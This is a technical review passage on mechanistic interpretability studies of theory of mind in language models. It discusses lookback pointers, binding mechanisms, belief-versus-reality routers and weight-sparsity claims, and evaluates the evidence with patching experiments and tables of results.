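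3. When it reaches the question, the words "Carla" and "cup" pick up their codes from the story. These codes then move to the final token, where the answer will appear.
4. In the **binding lookback**, the pair "second character, second object" at the final token serves as the pointer. It matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches the code "second drink".
5. In the **answer lookback**, the code "second drink" becomes the pointer. Attention finds the token with the same code and fetches the word "coffee".

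In the last two steps, the model fetches a reference first and the word "coffee" only later, as the patching experiments show. This looks roundabout, because the binding lookback already attends to "coffee" and could have fetched the word itself.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither address. The model then presumably retrieves no drink and answers "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode has no step for this case, even though it is the one where the character lacks information.

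They tested whether the character's code matters at all, since the object's code would be enough to answer every question with a known answer. In a question with the answer "unknown", they replaced the code at the character's name with the other character's code. The model's answer changed to the drink in the container, so the model uses the character's code to decide whether to name a drink.

### An answer that neither story gives

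The most convincing experiment uses two stories with the same question, what Carla believes the cup contains:

- Original: Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. The answer is "coffee".
- Donor: Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer is "tea".

Prakash and colleagues copied the residual vector at the final token from the donor run into the original run, one layer at a time. The model gives a different answer depending on what that vector contains.

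| What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| Only that the question is about Carla and the cup | coffee |
| The word "tea" | tea |
| The code "first drink" | beer |

In the 80-layer Llama-3-70B, patching at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer" for nearly all of the 80 story pairs tested. Patching after layer 56 made it answer "tea". So up to layer 52 the final token holds a reference to a drink, and between layers 52 and 56 the model replaces that reference with the word.

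Copying a value can't explain the answer "beer", but a disrupted model could also give it by defaulting to the first drink mentioned. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) largely rule out this second explanation in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They patched models reading lists of up to 20 items, and the answers tended to shift to the position the donor's question was about, or close to it, wherever that was in the list.

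The pointer takes up a small part of the vector. Swapping 20 of the 8,192 directions was enough to move the pointer, and swapping 33 was enough to move the word. Prakash and colleagues reported 9 and 30 in the first version of the paper, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

### Tracing the codes back through the story

Two further experiments test where the codes come from. In one, the donor story has the same characters, containers and drinks as the original, but its two sentences are swapped. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in the original run with the vectors for the same words in the donor run. This changes only the words' codes, so "beer" now has the codes for "second". The question about Carla and the cup still produces the pointer "second character, second object", which now leads to "beer". The model answered "beer" most reliably when they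 patched layers 33 to 38.

On Prakash and colleagues' account, the answer lookback needs the drink codes at these tokens until about layer 52, so the swap should keep working until then. They don't explain why the swap's effect is strongest so much earlier.

In the other experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed the source by replacing the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" in the original story with those from a donor story that mentions Carla and the cup first. They made the corresponding change for Bob and the bottle, and kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. The question then received the codes for "first" and the model answered "beer", as long as they patched somewhere between layers 20 and 34.

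When they also let the drinks update, the answer stayed "coffee". A lookback would produce this result, because the pointer and the address then change together. If the attendant renumbers both the ticket and the hanger, the customer still gets the right coat. Together, the two results are good evidence that both copies come from the same source.

| Tokens patched | What the patch changes | Layers in Llama-3-70B |
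|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story | source codes | 20–34 |
| Drinks in the story | addresses and drink codes | 33–38 |
| Final token | pointer to the drink | 34–52 |
| Final token | the word itself | after 56 |

The order of the ranges fits the account, since each piece of information appears in time for the step that needs it. The experiments don't establish which attention heads the mechanism depends on. Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query matrix reads from the directions that hold the pointer, and found that the heads that read most strongly are in the later layers. But they didn't remove these heads to see whether the answer lookback fails, or ablate everything else to see whether it still works. They have tested an algorithm and located its variables, but haven't isolated a circuit or measured its faithfulness.

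### How the model uses what a character saw

The explicit-visibility stories involve a third lookback. Suppose Carla fills the cup with beer, Bob fills the bottle with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The correct answer to what Carla believes is in the bottle is "unknown". In the donor story, the drinks are tea and water, and Carla can observe Bob, so the answer is "water".

Prakash and colleagues expected the patch to change the answer in the original story from "unknown" to "coffee". This is again an answer that neither story gives, so it would show that the patch carries information about who can see whom and not the name of a drink. They patched three sets of tokens:

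| Tokens patched | Layers at which the answer becomes "coffee" |
|---|---|
| The sentences about visibility | 10–23 |
| The question and everything after it | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a "visibility ID" at the sentences about who can observe whom, then copies it to the question. Between layers 24 and 31, the copy at the question is the pointer and the copy at the sentences is the address. Patching only one creates a mismatch, so the lookback fails, while patching both keeps them consistent.

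The gap in the middle layers is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. Several heads could produce the same gap by moving the information from the sentences to the question over layers 24 to 31, without any matching codes. Halfway through, patching either place alone would miss part of the information, and patching both would work. The experiment shows that the model uses the statement about visibility and roughly when the information reaches the question, but not that the model retrieves it with a pointer and an address.

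Prakash and colleagues report that they couldn't determine the payload. They suspect it is the observed character's ordering ID. If so, Bob's ordering ID could join the pointer, "Bob, bottle" would match an address, and the model would infer Carla's belief by looking up what Bob did.

To test this, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the first one, to the sentence about the observed character's action, or to both. Each block made the patch less successful. This is expected up to about layer 15, because the names in the second visibility sentence still have to collect their own codes. But the effect persisted in later layers, especially when both earlier sentences were blocked, so the model seems to fetch something else from them. The experiment helps locate the source of the payload but doesn't identify its content.

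Two-character stories can't show whether the payload means "Carla sees Bob" or "Carla sees everything". If Carla can see Bob, she knows everything there is to know in the story, so both meanings would produce the same answers. Adding a third character would distinguish them. Prakash and colleagues wrote stories with three characters, three objects and three states, but none of the three models they tested could consistently solve the version with visibility.

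The access condition is therefore only partly met. The model's answer depends on information about who could observe the action, which a rule based on the first or last drink would not use. However, the story states that information explicitly, whereas in the cup story the model must infer from Anna's leaving the room that she missed the repainting.

### The evidence from Qwen2.5-14B

Prakash and colleagues repeated all the whole-vector swaps described so far on Qwen2.5-14B, with the same pairs of stories, and conclude that it uses the same mechanism as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The repeated swaps include the experiment in which the answer matches neither run, so the strongest evidence for a reference also exists for a small model. Qwen is also from a different model family, so the mechanism is less likely to be an accident of Llama's training.

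Qwen2.5-14B matches Llama in the sequence of steps. It has 48 layers, so Llama's layer numbers can't carry over directly, and Prakash and colleagues plot Qwen's results as curves without naming layer ranges. They didn't search for subspaces in Qwen or in the 405-billion-parameter Llama because of the computation required. The claim that the codes take up only a few dozen directions therefore rests on one large model, and the work isn't evidence of a sparse belief mechanism in a small one.

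The three-character patching experiments also used Qwen2.5-14B. It answered reliably without visibility statements, and the binding and answer lookbacks appeared again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be an obvious next model to test for these two lookbacks, since it scored 94.8% in the no-visibility condition.

### Does the account carry over to BigToM?

BigToM stories, such as the one about Noor and the milk pitcher, are less artificial than CausalToM stories and include characters whose beliefs are actually false. Prakash and colleagues could run only some of their experiments on these stories, all with Llama-3-70B, and call the results preliminary.

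The best of these took the donor from an unrelated story. In the original, a version of Noor's story, the right answer was the second state, almond milk. The donor's answer was the first state in its own story, "thrilling plot". After the swap at the final token, Llama answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. The vector from the donor's story doesn't contain the words "oat milk", so it must have supplied a reference to the first of two states.

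The layers are close to those for CausalToM:

| Patch in Llama-3-70B | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, pointer to the state | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, the word itself | after 56 | after 59 |
| Sentence about visibility only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only | after 31 | after 26 |

In the visibility experiments on BigToM, the character had a false belief in the original story and a true one in the donor story, or vice versa. Patching in the donor's vectors for the sentence about what the character saw made the model switch its answer to the other state. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the mechanism handles false beliefs, but it comes from swapping whole vectors in a single large model.

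One reason for caution is that "first" may not refer to order in the text. BigToM stories describe the original state before the changed one, so the code could equally represent "the old state" and "the new state". CausalToM has the same problem, because the character mentioned first also acts first. A story told in reverse, like the third version of the cup story, would separate order of mention from order of events.

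The other reason is that the subspace that holds the pointer in CausalToM differs from the one that holds it in BigToM, even though the pointer seems to do the same job in both, at nearly the same layers. Prakash and colleagues leave this difference for future work. A subspace found with one kind of story may therefore fail to control answers about another, so a claim to have found "the belief subspace" of a model needs tests on more than one dataset.

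### What happens with many characters

With two characters, an ordering ID only has to distinguish the first from the second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied longer lists and found that models use more than order to retrieve a fact. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In their tasks, a model reads a list of facts and answers a question about one of them, without having to track beliefs.

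Their method extends the "beer" experiment. In one example, the original list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the final token's vector from the donor run into the original run, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. Each kind of reference leads to a different word.

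| What the copied vector carries | Mechanism | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The second person in the list" | positional | jam |
| "Ann" | lexical | ale |
| A direct reference to "pie" | reflexive | pie |
| Nothing relevant | none | tea |

The positional mechanism corresponds to ordering IDs. The lexical mechanism searches for the fact that contains the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism is needed because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" can't store anything about "tea", so a model asked who loves tea can't search for a name labelled "tea". But the token "tea" can hold a reference to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question.

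To check that this was a reference and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donor answers that were not in the original list, such as "cod". The patched model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after the donor run had fetched the word.

In lists of 20 facts, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for facts at the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers after patching. Many of the other answers were words from neighbouring facts, so the model tracked position only roughly there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and compensate for this. In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms point to the same fact, and the model usually answers correctly.

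Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the answer in fact i:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the facts that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ varies with position and is greatest near the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so each of those two terms raises the logit of a single fact. The weights come from fitting the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers after patching.

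The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on patched runs it had not been fitted to, where 1 means identical probabilities. A rule that puts all the probability on the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all 20 facts as equally likely. That comparison somewhat understates how much position matters, because the bell curve alone, without the other two terms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Position still matters a lot in long lists, but as an approximate location instead of an exact number.

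Does this undermine the ordering-ID account? For two-character stories, it doesn't. Each character there is either first or last, where position works best. The "beer" experiment also gave the lexical mechanism a chance to win, since both questions were about Carla and the cup, and a search for those words would have led to "coffee". The model answered "beer" almost every time, so position must have outweighed any lexical signal. (The experiment says little about the reflexive mechanism, because "tea" does not occur in the original story.)

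This account needs further tests before it can be extended to longer stories. If beliefs depend on the same kind of retrieval, a model given a story about twenty party guests should sometimes attribute one guest's belief to a guest mentioned nearby. Long passages between the facts would probably make this worse. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler to the lists, Gemma-2-2B's positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first fact. A model that mixed up the guests would fail a belief test even if it had correctly tracked who saw what, so tests with many characters need control questions about who did what.

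*Mixing Mechanisms* also helps to explain what very small models lack. Gemma-2-2B correctly answered 98% of questions about which box holds an object, so a model with two billion parameters can store and fetch facts by reference. CausalToM scores suggest that handling visibility is harder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does almost as well as the 14-billion-parameter version when each character knows only about their own container, but falls 19 points behind when it has to use a statement about who can see whom.

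## Where does a model keep belief apart from reality?

In a false-belief story, the model has to choose between two values for the same object, which it didn't have to do in the main stories that Prakash and colleagues wrote. After reading "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model has to answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup really is. Steele and colleagues studied how models do this in a July 2026 preprint, using Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

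They conclude that a model stores believed and true colours in the same way, in what they call a value slot. A separate subspace at the end of the question, the router, selects which colour the model gives. The evidence for the router is fairly strong. The evidence for the value slot is also solid, but it supports a weaker claim than the name suggests.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues asked whether a model stores stated beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") separately from inferred ones. For the inferred beliefs, they used their visibility stories, in which Carol sees only one of the two painters.

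They ran distributed alignment search at the colour word on which the right answer depends. They trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then tried each on the other kind of story. If F is the share of answers that change to the donor's colour, the result comes down to

transfer = (F other − F random) / (F own − F random)

where "own" is the kind of question the subspace was trained on and "random" is a random subspace of the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subspace changes 93% of answers on its own questions and 75% on the others, while a random one changes 3%. The transfer is then 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

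In base models, transfer between stated and inferred beliefs ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, and the subspaces for the two kinds of belief shared about three directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from inferred to stated beliefs was 0.89, but transfer the other way was only 0.47. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes the model better at working out beliefs and so adds something to inferred beliefs that stated ones lack. This can't be a general effect of instruction tuning, because transfer in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was nearly symmetrical.

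Inferred and stated beliefs depend on different parts of the text. The team showed this by changing the stories and looking only at the models' answers. For inferred beliefs, they swapped which painter Carol sees. For stated beliefs, they added or altered a sentence about who saw what. They used 200 stories per model.

| Model | Inferred belief switches to the other colour | Stated belief stays the same |
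|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 95% |

The models therefore use the sentence about visibility only when the answer depends on it. As noted earlier, though, a model could pass this test by finding the name after "sees" and looking up that painter's colour.

A smaller test on GPT-4o-mini put the two kinds of evidence in conflict. The story stated a belief about an object's colour, and then somebody repainted the object. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when the character didn't, so it wasn't just repeating the last colour mentioned. If the story restated the belief after a visible repainting, the model always went back to the stated colour. The team hasn't repeated this test on an open model.

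Steele and colleagues describe inferred belief as a lookback that depends on visibility and writes its result into the slot. The word "writes" is a problem if the story describes the painting first and only afterwards says who saw it. In that case, the activation at "blue" is identical whether or not Carol was watching, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The subspace at that word can hold the colour that Anna painted but not the fact that Carol believes it, so the model has to combine the two at some later token. The shared subspace is therefore better evidence that the model has one format for colours than that it has one format for beliefs.

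### The slot ignores whose colour it is

The next experiment supports that reading. Its stories contained a stated belief and a conflicting fact, and the team trained one subspace on questions about the belief and another on questions about reality. The subspace trained on belief moved reality answers 89 to 95% as far as it moved belief answers. If the model stored "blue, according to Anna" differently from "red, in fact", each subspace should have worked only on the questions it was trained on. The table averages both directions of transfer.

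| Model | Accuracy, belief question | Accuracy, reality question | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

Random subspaces scored about 0.03. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. Transfer was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when the stories used materials instead of colours.

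In Qwen2.5-14B, belief and reality have more in common (0.95) than stated and inferred belief do (0.74 in one direction and 0.79 in the other). That would be strange if the slot had anything to do with beliefs. The wording of the stories may explain this result. "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "in reality the cup is red" both end in "the cup is" and a colour, whereas the model has to infer the other beliefs from sentences about painting. On this view, the slot is the part of a colour word's activation that later layers read as its colour, and any model that answers by retrieving a colour from the text should have one.

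The result is still a useful warning. A researcher who intervened only at the colour words would find no separation between belief and reality, and might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

### How the question selects a colour

The separation shows up at the last token of the question. The experiment that found it needs care, because anything copied into the last token might bring a colour with it. Steele and colleagues deal with this by using a donor text about a different object in a different colour. With colours chosen for illustration, it works like this:

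1. The test story says that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red. It ends with a neutral prompt such as "The cup is", which the model usually completes with "red".
2. The donor text is about somebody's belief that a hat is green.
3. The researchers copy a small part of the last token's vector from the donor run into the test run.
4. They check which colour the model gives.

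| What the copied part carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| A colour | green |
| A signal to answer with the belief | blue |

The hat is green but Anna believes it is blue, so only her belief explains the answer "blue". If the hat were blue, the answer could have come from either the hat or her belief.

The models answered with the test story's own believed colour in 100% of cases, never the donor's. In the reverse experiment, copying from a text about reality made the models answer a question about Anna's belief with the true colour every time. Both results come from 90 test stories per model that the search had not trained on. Because the search was designed to find directions that flip answers, the flips are less informative than the team's later work with the subspaces.

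The subspace that turns answers towards belief mostly doesn't turn them towards reality, which suggests that the model doesn't use a single switch for both. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router achieved 0.16 of the full effect when the team used it to switch answers to reality, and the reality router achieved 0.01 when they used it to switch answers to belief. In Mistral and OLMo-2, neither figure was above 0.01. The highest such figure the preprint mentions for any version of Qwen is 0.28.

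All of these values are below 0.30, the limit that Steele and colleagues set for calling the routers separate. They set it before running Mistral and OLMo-2 but not before running Qwen, so only Mistral and OLMo-2 were tested against a limit fixed in advance, and both pass easily.

The routers also point in different directions. The closest pair of directions in the two subspaces has a cosine of 0.19 to 0.28, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. For two random eight-dimensional subspaces in vectors of this length, that cosine would typically be about 0.09, so the routers are nearly independent but overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

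A router trained on "believes" also worked in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the text used "reckons" or "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect one verb.

### Removing the router

Copying shows what a subspace can do. To find out whether the model relies on it, the team removed it from the last token during an ordinary run, with no donor:

new vector = x − Px

Here P keeps the part of x that lies in the router's subspace, as in the earlier copying formula. The table shows how often the model still gave the right colour.

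| Model and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

In OLMo-2, removing either a random subspace of the same size or the other question's router changed accuracy by less than 0.01. This nearly meets the specificity condition from the first section, since removing one small part spoils answers about what Anna thinks but leaves answers about the cup intact. The specificity is narrow, however, because a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that routers trained on fiction or counterfactuals also control answers about beliefs.

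The drop to zero is odd, however. If the removal only erased information about which question was being asked, the model should answer as it does with the neutral prompt, where every model gives the true colour at least 75% of the time. That would explain the wrong answers about belief, but OLMo-2 also got 98% of the reality questions wrong after the removal, moving towards the believed colour. Setting the subspace to zero therefore seems to push the answer towards the colour the question didn't ask for, as well as removing information. Replacing the subspace with its average over belief and reality questions would be a less disruptive test. Removal also can't fully rule out the possibility that the subspace works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as the section on tracing circuits explained.

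### Why a probe finds a tag that the slot lacks

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word alone classifies whether the word belongs to the belief or to reality with 100% balanced accuracy in layers 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels stay near chance. This result seems to conflict with the fact that the slot at the same word does not distinguish between the two.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, whereas the search keeps a direction only if copying it helps change the answer to the donor's colour. The word "blue" comes after "Anna believes" and the word "red" comes after "in reality". Attention can copy that context to the colour word in the first layer, and a probe will detect it there even if the model never uses it. An activation might have one coordinate for the colour and another for the kind of clause. Swapping the colour coordinate turns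 "blue" into "green" in either clause, so the search keeps it. If the donor word also comes from a belief clause, swapping the clause coordinate changes nothing, so including it does not help.

The model may still use the second coordinate, since the experiments show only that the tag is separate from the colour. When the question is about Anna, something has to direct attention to "blue" rather than "red". The words "Anna believes" can't hold the colour, because they come before it, so the link between the belief and its colour has to be at the colour word or somewhere after it. The information that the probe reads is an obvious candidate for that link.

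### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues also have preliminary results on what one character thinks another believes, which they describe as the least replicated in the paper. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief controlled answers about what Ben thinks Anna believes at 0.90 of its own range, and the reverse figure was 1.00. Both kinds of question therefore seem to use the same slot, as expected if the slot just holds colours.

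Separating the routers requires a story with three colours. If Ben knows what Anna thinks, "Anna thinks the cup is" and "Ben thinks Anna thinks the cup is" have the same answer, so no experiment could show which question the model was answering. If the story involves deception, Ben can be wrong about what Anna thinks. For example, the cup might be red, while Anna thinks it is blue and Ben thinks she thinks it is green.

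Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B handled such stories well enough, with worked examples in the prompt. In that model, the question about Ben's view of Anna had its own router. Transfer between this router and the one for Anna's belief was 0.00 in both directions, and the donor's colour never appeared in the answers. A model may therefore need a new router for each level of nesting. But the slot result comes from a different model, so nobody has yet shown both results in the same one.

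### Gaps in the evidence

The most awkward result is a failed control. If the router is a switch, setting it to "belief" when the question is already about a belief should change nothing. In Qwen, doing so partly disrupted the answers. The team attributes this to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. That may be right, but it means the copied part contains something besides the choice between belief and reality. In Mistral, the answer was preserved in 66.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for a random subspace, so the control was inconclusive. Under a stricter criterion that includes this control, the router result in Qwen2.5-7B holds for three of five random seeds.

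Qwen2.5-7B is also less reliable than the table of accuracies suggests. Both its base and instruction-tuned versions were accurate enough on both questions in only one of five samples of stories, although transfer in the slot stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 throughout. The 14-billion-parameter model was accurate enough on all five samples, with transfer between 0.89 and 0.96, so it is better evidence for the claim.

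The stories use few sentence patterns, and nearly all the answers are colours. Real stories rarely include the phrase "in reality", and the router may depend on such an explicit contrast. The paraphrase test covered three verbs in one model.

Steele and colleagues also haven't traced how the model gets from what a character saw to what the character believes. They show that the answer depends on the sentence about visibility, but they don't identify the attention heads that use it. They locate the slot and the router only to somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model's layers. Their claim of sparseness therefore applies only to directions, and the mechanism may still involve many heads.

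No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. Steele's (2026) *Mental Spaces Corpus* makes this easier by providing stories with two competing colours in random order, including some with nested beliefs. According to its documentation, these are not the exact data behind the published numbers, so a replication with the corpus would test whether the findings extend to similar stories but couldn't check the original figures.

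### Is the router the lookback's pointer?

The lookback account and the slot-and-router account describe overlapping parts of the same task.

| | Lookback | Slot and router |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How a question about a character and an object leads to the right word | How a question selects one of two colours for the same object |
| Main evidence | Llama-3-70B, with whole-vector swaps repeated in Qwen2.5-14B | Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families |
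| Belief in conflict with fact | Preliminary tests on BigToM | Every router experiment |
| What it leaves open | Whether reality has a code of its own | How the selected colour gets to the answer |

The two accounts fit together easily. The router could be part of the lookback's pointer, the tag that the probe finds could be part of the address, and the colour in the slot could be the payload. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues say their belief experiments show that the two accounts describe stages of one mechanism. The experiments don't establish that, because none of them tests whether the router directs attention to the colour words.

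Alternatively, both colours may reach the last token anyway, and the router may only select between them there. This is a serious possibility because, in the companion paper, probes could decode both colours from a later mention of the object in models with about three billion parameters.

Attention scores can separate the two. If copying the router changes the last token's vector by r, then a head's score for "blue" relative to "red" changes by

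r W_QK (x_blue − x_red)ᵀ

For a pointer to Anna's belief, this should be positive in the heads that fetch the colour. Blocking those heads from attending to the colour words should also stop the router from working. If both colours are already at the last token, blocking attention from that layer onwards should make no difference.

The best test would adapt the experiment in which Prakash and colleagues changed the addresses in a story. A researcher would swap the belief and reality tags at "blue" and "red" without changing the colours. If the router is a pointer to those tags, "Anna thinks the cup is" should now produce "red". Switching the router to reality as well should bring back "blue", because "blue" would now carry the reality tag. A router that selects between colours already at the last token could also pass this test if the tags travel with the colours. The researcher would therefore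 have to swap the tags after the layer at which the colours reach the last token, when the swap would affect only a pointer that had not yet retrieved its colour.

A story with two believers would then show what the pointer contains. Suppose Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is really red. On the lookback account, the pointer includes a code for the first or second character, so a donor question about the second believer in another story should make the model answer "green". A general signal for "belief" would not favour Ben's colour over Anna's. With only one believer, both possibilities predict the same answer.

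## Does theory of mind depend on a tiny fraction of a model's weights?

The slot and the router each take up few directions, but they could depend on any number of weights. In the best-known claim about weights, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's weights significantly lowers its theory-of-mind score. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 80,000 weights. But the same change also impairs copying text and answering exam questions, and in most of the models it lowered scores on control stories more than on false-belief stories. These weights probably help the model use what it has read, whether or not the question concerns a belief.

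The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The journal abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted in *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, is nearly identical to the April 2025 preprint's and gives the same 0.001% figure. The detailed numbers below are from the preprint.

### How the method selects weights

Wu and colleagues wrote stories modelled on Kosinski's benchmark. In one, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out, and his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet. The model has to complete "James will look for the keys in the". The researchers then selected a subset of the model's weights.

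1. They compute the loss, which is −ln p(right word), at the last token of each story.
2. For each weight w, they compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to w.
3. They square the gradients and average them over the n stories, which gives the weight a sensitivity score: s(w) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ².
4. In each matrix, they select the fraction κ of weights with the highest scores.
5. They repeat the procedure on C4, a large collection of web text, and drop any weight that is also in the top fraction there.
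6. They replace each remaining weight with the average of the unselected weights in its matrix.

The gradients are squared because, late in training, their average is close to zero: some stories favour a higher value of the weight and others a lower one. The harm from a small change δ then depends on the curvature of the loss, which the average squared gradient approximates:

increase in loss ≈ ½ s(w) δ²

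This approach treats each weight separately. In a sample from Llama-3-8B, Wu and colleagues found that interactions between pairs of weights were orders of magnitude smaller than the effects of single weights. But 240,000 weights form nearly 29 billion pairs, so small interactions could still add up.

Step 5 removes the weights that matter most on web text, to protect general language ability. Without it, the models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. However, a weight that just misses the cut-off stays on the list, even if it matters a lot for web text. Web text is also a poor comparison because the right answer to a story is always the name of a thing or place in the text, while most words in web text can be predicted without looking anything up. A weight that helps to fetch a word from earlier in the text could therefore pass step 5 even if it has nothing to do with beliefs.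 In one of the printed examples, "The keys will be taken out of the", the right answer depends on where the keys really are, not where someone believes they are.

Wu and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.005% in steps of 0.0002%, and reported the value that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. For Llama-3-8B, that value was 0.003%, or up to 240,000 weights. The score fell most at 0.001% or less in only four of the 14 models with the usual kind of position encoding.

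The researchers set the fraction themselves, so the method would return a sparse set even if the model used all its weights to track beliefs. They also apply that fraction to each matrix separately, which spreads the selected weights across all the layers. The experiment can show how much altering a small set of weights harms the model, but not that the rest of the model is unnecessary.

### What happened to the scores

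The table gives results for six of the 15 models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Model | Theory-of-mind score before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 | 49.00 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.56 | 50.94 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
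| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.69 | 39.62 | 9.77 | 10.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 | 43.44 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 | 38.13 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 | 63.44 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Altering the same number of random weights had almost no effect, so the drops in score aren't just noise. But choosing the most harmful κ on the same test used to measure the drops exaggerates them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even the most harmful setting barely changed the score.

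Perplexity rose by 21% in Llama-3-8B, although Wu and colleagues call the increases marginal. An intact Llama-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 7.82 and a theory-of-mind score of 50.63, so the damaged Llama-3-8B resembles a model less than half its size on both measures. Llama-3.1-8B supports their claim better, since its theory-of-mind score fell by almost ten points while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But a small change in perplexity doesn't rule out general damage. A model can predict many of the words in an encyclopedia article from the few words just before them, so it could lose some of its ability to find information further back without much effect on perplexity.

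### Did false-belief questions suffer most?

The theory-of-mind score is an average over eight tasks, only two of which involve a false belief. The other six are controls in which the character's belief is true. Four of the tasks are about James and his keys, and four are about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The table shows all eight tasks for two versions of the same model.

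| Task | Llama-3-8B before | After | Llama-3-8B-Instruct before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sam reads the wrong label (false belief)* | 66.0 | 32.0 | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| The label is right | 83.5 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Somebody tells Sam what is inside | 94.5 | 81.5 | 89.5 | 66.5 |
| Sam looks inside | 42.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 17.0 |
| *Linda moves the keys while James is out (false belief)* | 48.0 | 20.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
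| Nobody moves the keys | 63.0 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Linda tells James about the move | 73.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 23.0 |
| James watches the move | 23.5 | 25.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

The base model fits the claim well. Its false-belief scores fell by 31 points on average, while its control scores fell by less than seven. The instruction-tuned model shows the opposite pattern. Its false-belief scores rose by about two points on average, while its control scores fell by 13.

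The damaged model seems more inclined to name the label regardless of what Sam knows, which would explain the rise from 87.5% to 96% without any improvement in theory of mind. When Sam looks inside the bag, the right answer is "popcorn", and accuracy there fell from 41% to 17%. Steering produced the same kind of trade-off in Mistral.

Across the 14 models with the usual position encoding, false-belief scores fell by an average of 8.7 points and control scores by 12.7. Control scores fell further in nine of the models. This comparison is slightly unfair to Wu and colleagues, because a low score has less room to fall and six of the models started below 35% on false beliefs. Among the other eight, false-belief scores fell further in four and control scores in four. If the weights were specific to theory of mind, false-belief scores should have fallen further in far more of the models.

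In the story where nobody moves the keys, James's belief matches the facts throughout. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.5% to 42.5% on this story. A model could answer correctly just by tracking the keys, so the drop must involve something more basic than attributing a belief.

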